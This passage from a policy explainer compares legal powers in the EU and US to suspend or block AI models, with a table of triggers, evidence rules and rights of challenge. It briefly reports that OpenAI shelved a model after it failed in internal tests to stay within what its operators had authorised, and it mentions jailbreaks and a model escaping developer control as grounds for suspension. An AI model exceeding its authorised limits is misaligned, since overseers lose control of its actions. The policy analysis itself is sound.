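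The Act applies the procedural rules of EU product-safety law, which require the Commission to state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also challenge the measure in the EU's courts. It is unclear whether the Commission had used the power by December. The power's main weakness against cyberattacks is that it covers only the EU market, so an attacker could still reach the model by appearing to be somewhere else, as Italians did when ChatGPT was blocked.

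Several proposals in Congress would replace the improvised American power with a specific one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

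The bill might not have applied to Fable 5. It is much better suited to a product that is already causing damage than to a newly launched one that might. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If that revenue test applies to each model separately, a three-day-old model could not meet it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which could exclude a bypass that researchers found in an experiment.

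Anthropic circulated its own draft AI bill in October. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

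This draft would meet most of the open letter's conditions, and a judge can act quickly. But its threshold is very high for cybercrime. A wave of ransomware that cost small hospitals $800 million would not qualify unless it also endangered enough patients. Officials would struggle to prove that any particular jailbreak was about to cause damage on that scale, and the published evidence about the Amazon technique fell far short of showing this. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill.

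The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author. In the Senate, leaders of both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let officials block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

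| Power | Trigger | Evidence required | Right to challenge | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Risk of diversion to military intelligence, or technology essential to national security | None that officials must publish | No hearing beforehand; narrow grounds in court | Yes, in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Commission finds a restriction necessary and appropriate | Stated grounds, which can include an evaluation | Response before the measure, or soon after it in an emergency; EU courts | Unclear |
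| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident involving a large commercial system | Incident report, then consultation with other agencies | Unclear | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or severely injured | Enough to persuade a federal judge | Judge decides before any suspension | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous deployment | Unclear during the rewrite | Unclear | Not law |
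| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Under negotiation | Federal court | Not law |

The existing American power is the fastest and least constrained. Anthropic's draft might be too narrow to use against anything short of a catastrophe. The European rules come closest to combining speed with a right of reply. None of these powers can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

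### When the developer withholds a model

A government needs none of these powers if the developer decides not to release a model. In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its operators had authorised, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic had taken a less drastic step in April, when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale but gave it to selected defenders.

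OpenAI's decision, like the limited preview of GPT-5.6, did not take away a model that defenders already relied on. The developer also has better evidence than any outsider, because its staff can study the model for months. The delay can also be short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision became public.

However, OpenAI acted because of how the model itself behaved, which could embarrass or endanger the company directly. A jailbreak mostly endangers other people, so the decision is weak evidence that a developer would hold back a model because it could be jailbroken. Withdrawing a product after launch also costs more than postponing it, and in June Amodei defended Fable 5's safeguards when officials pressed him to take the model down. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model kept from the public can still be unsafe inside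 the laboratory.
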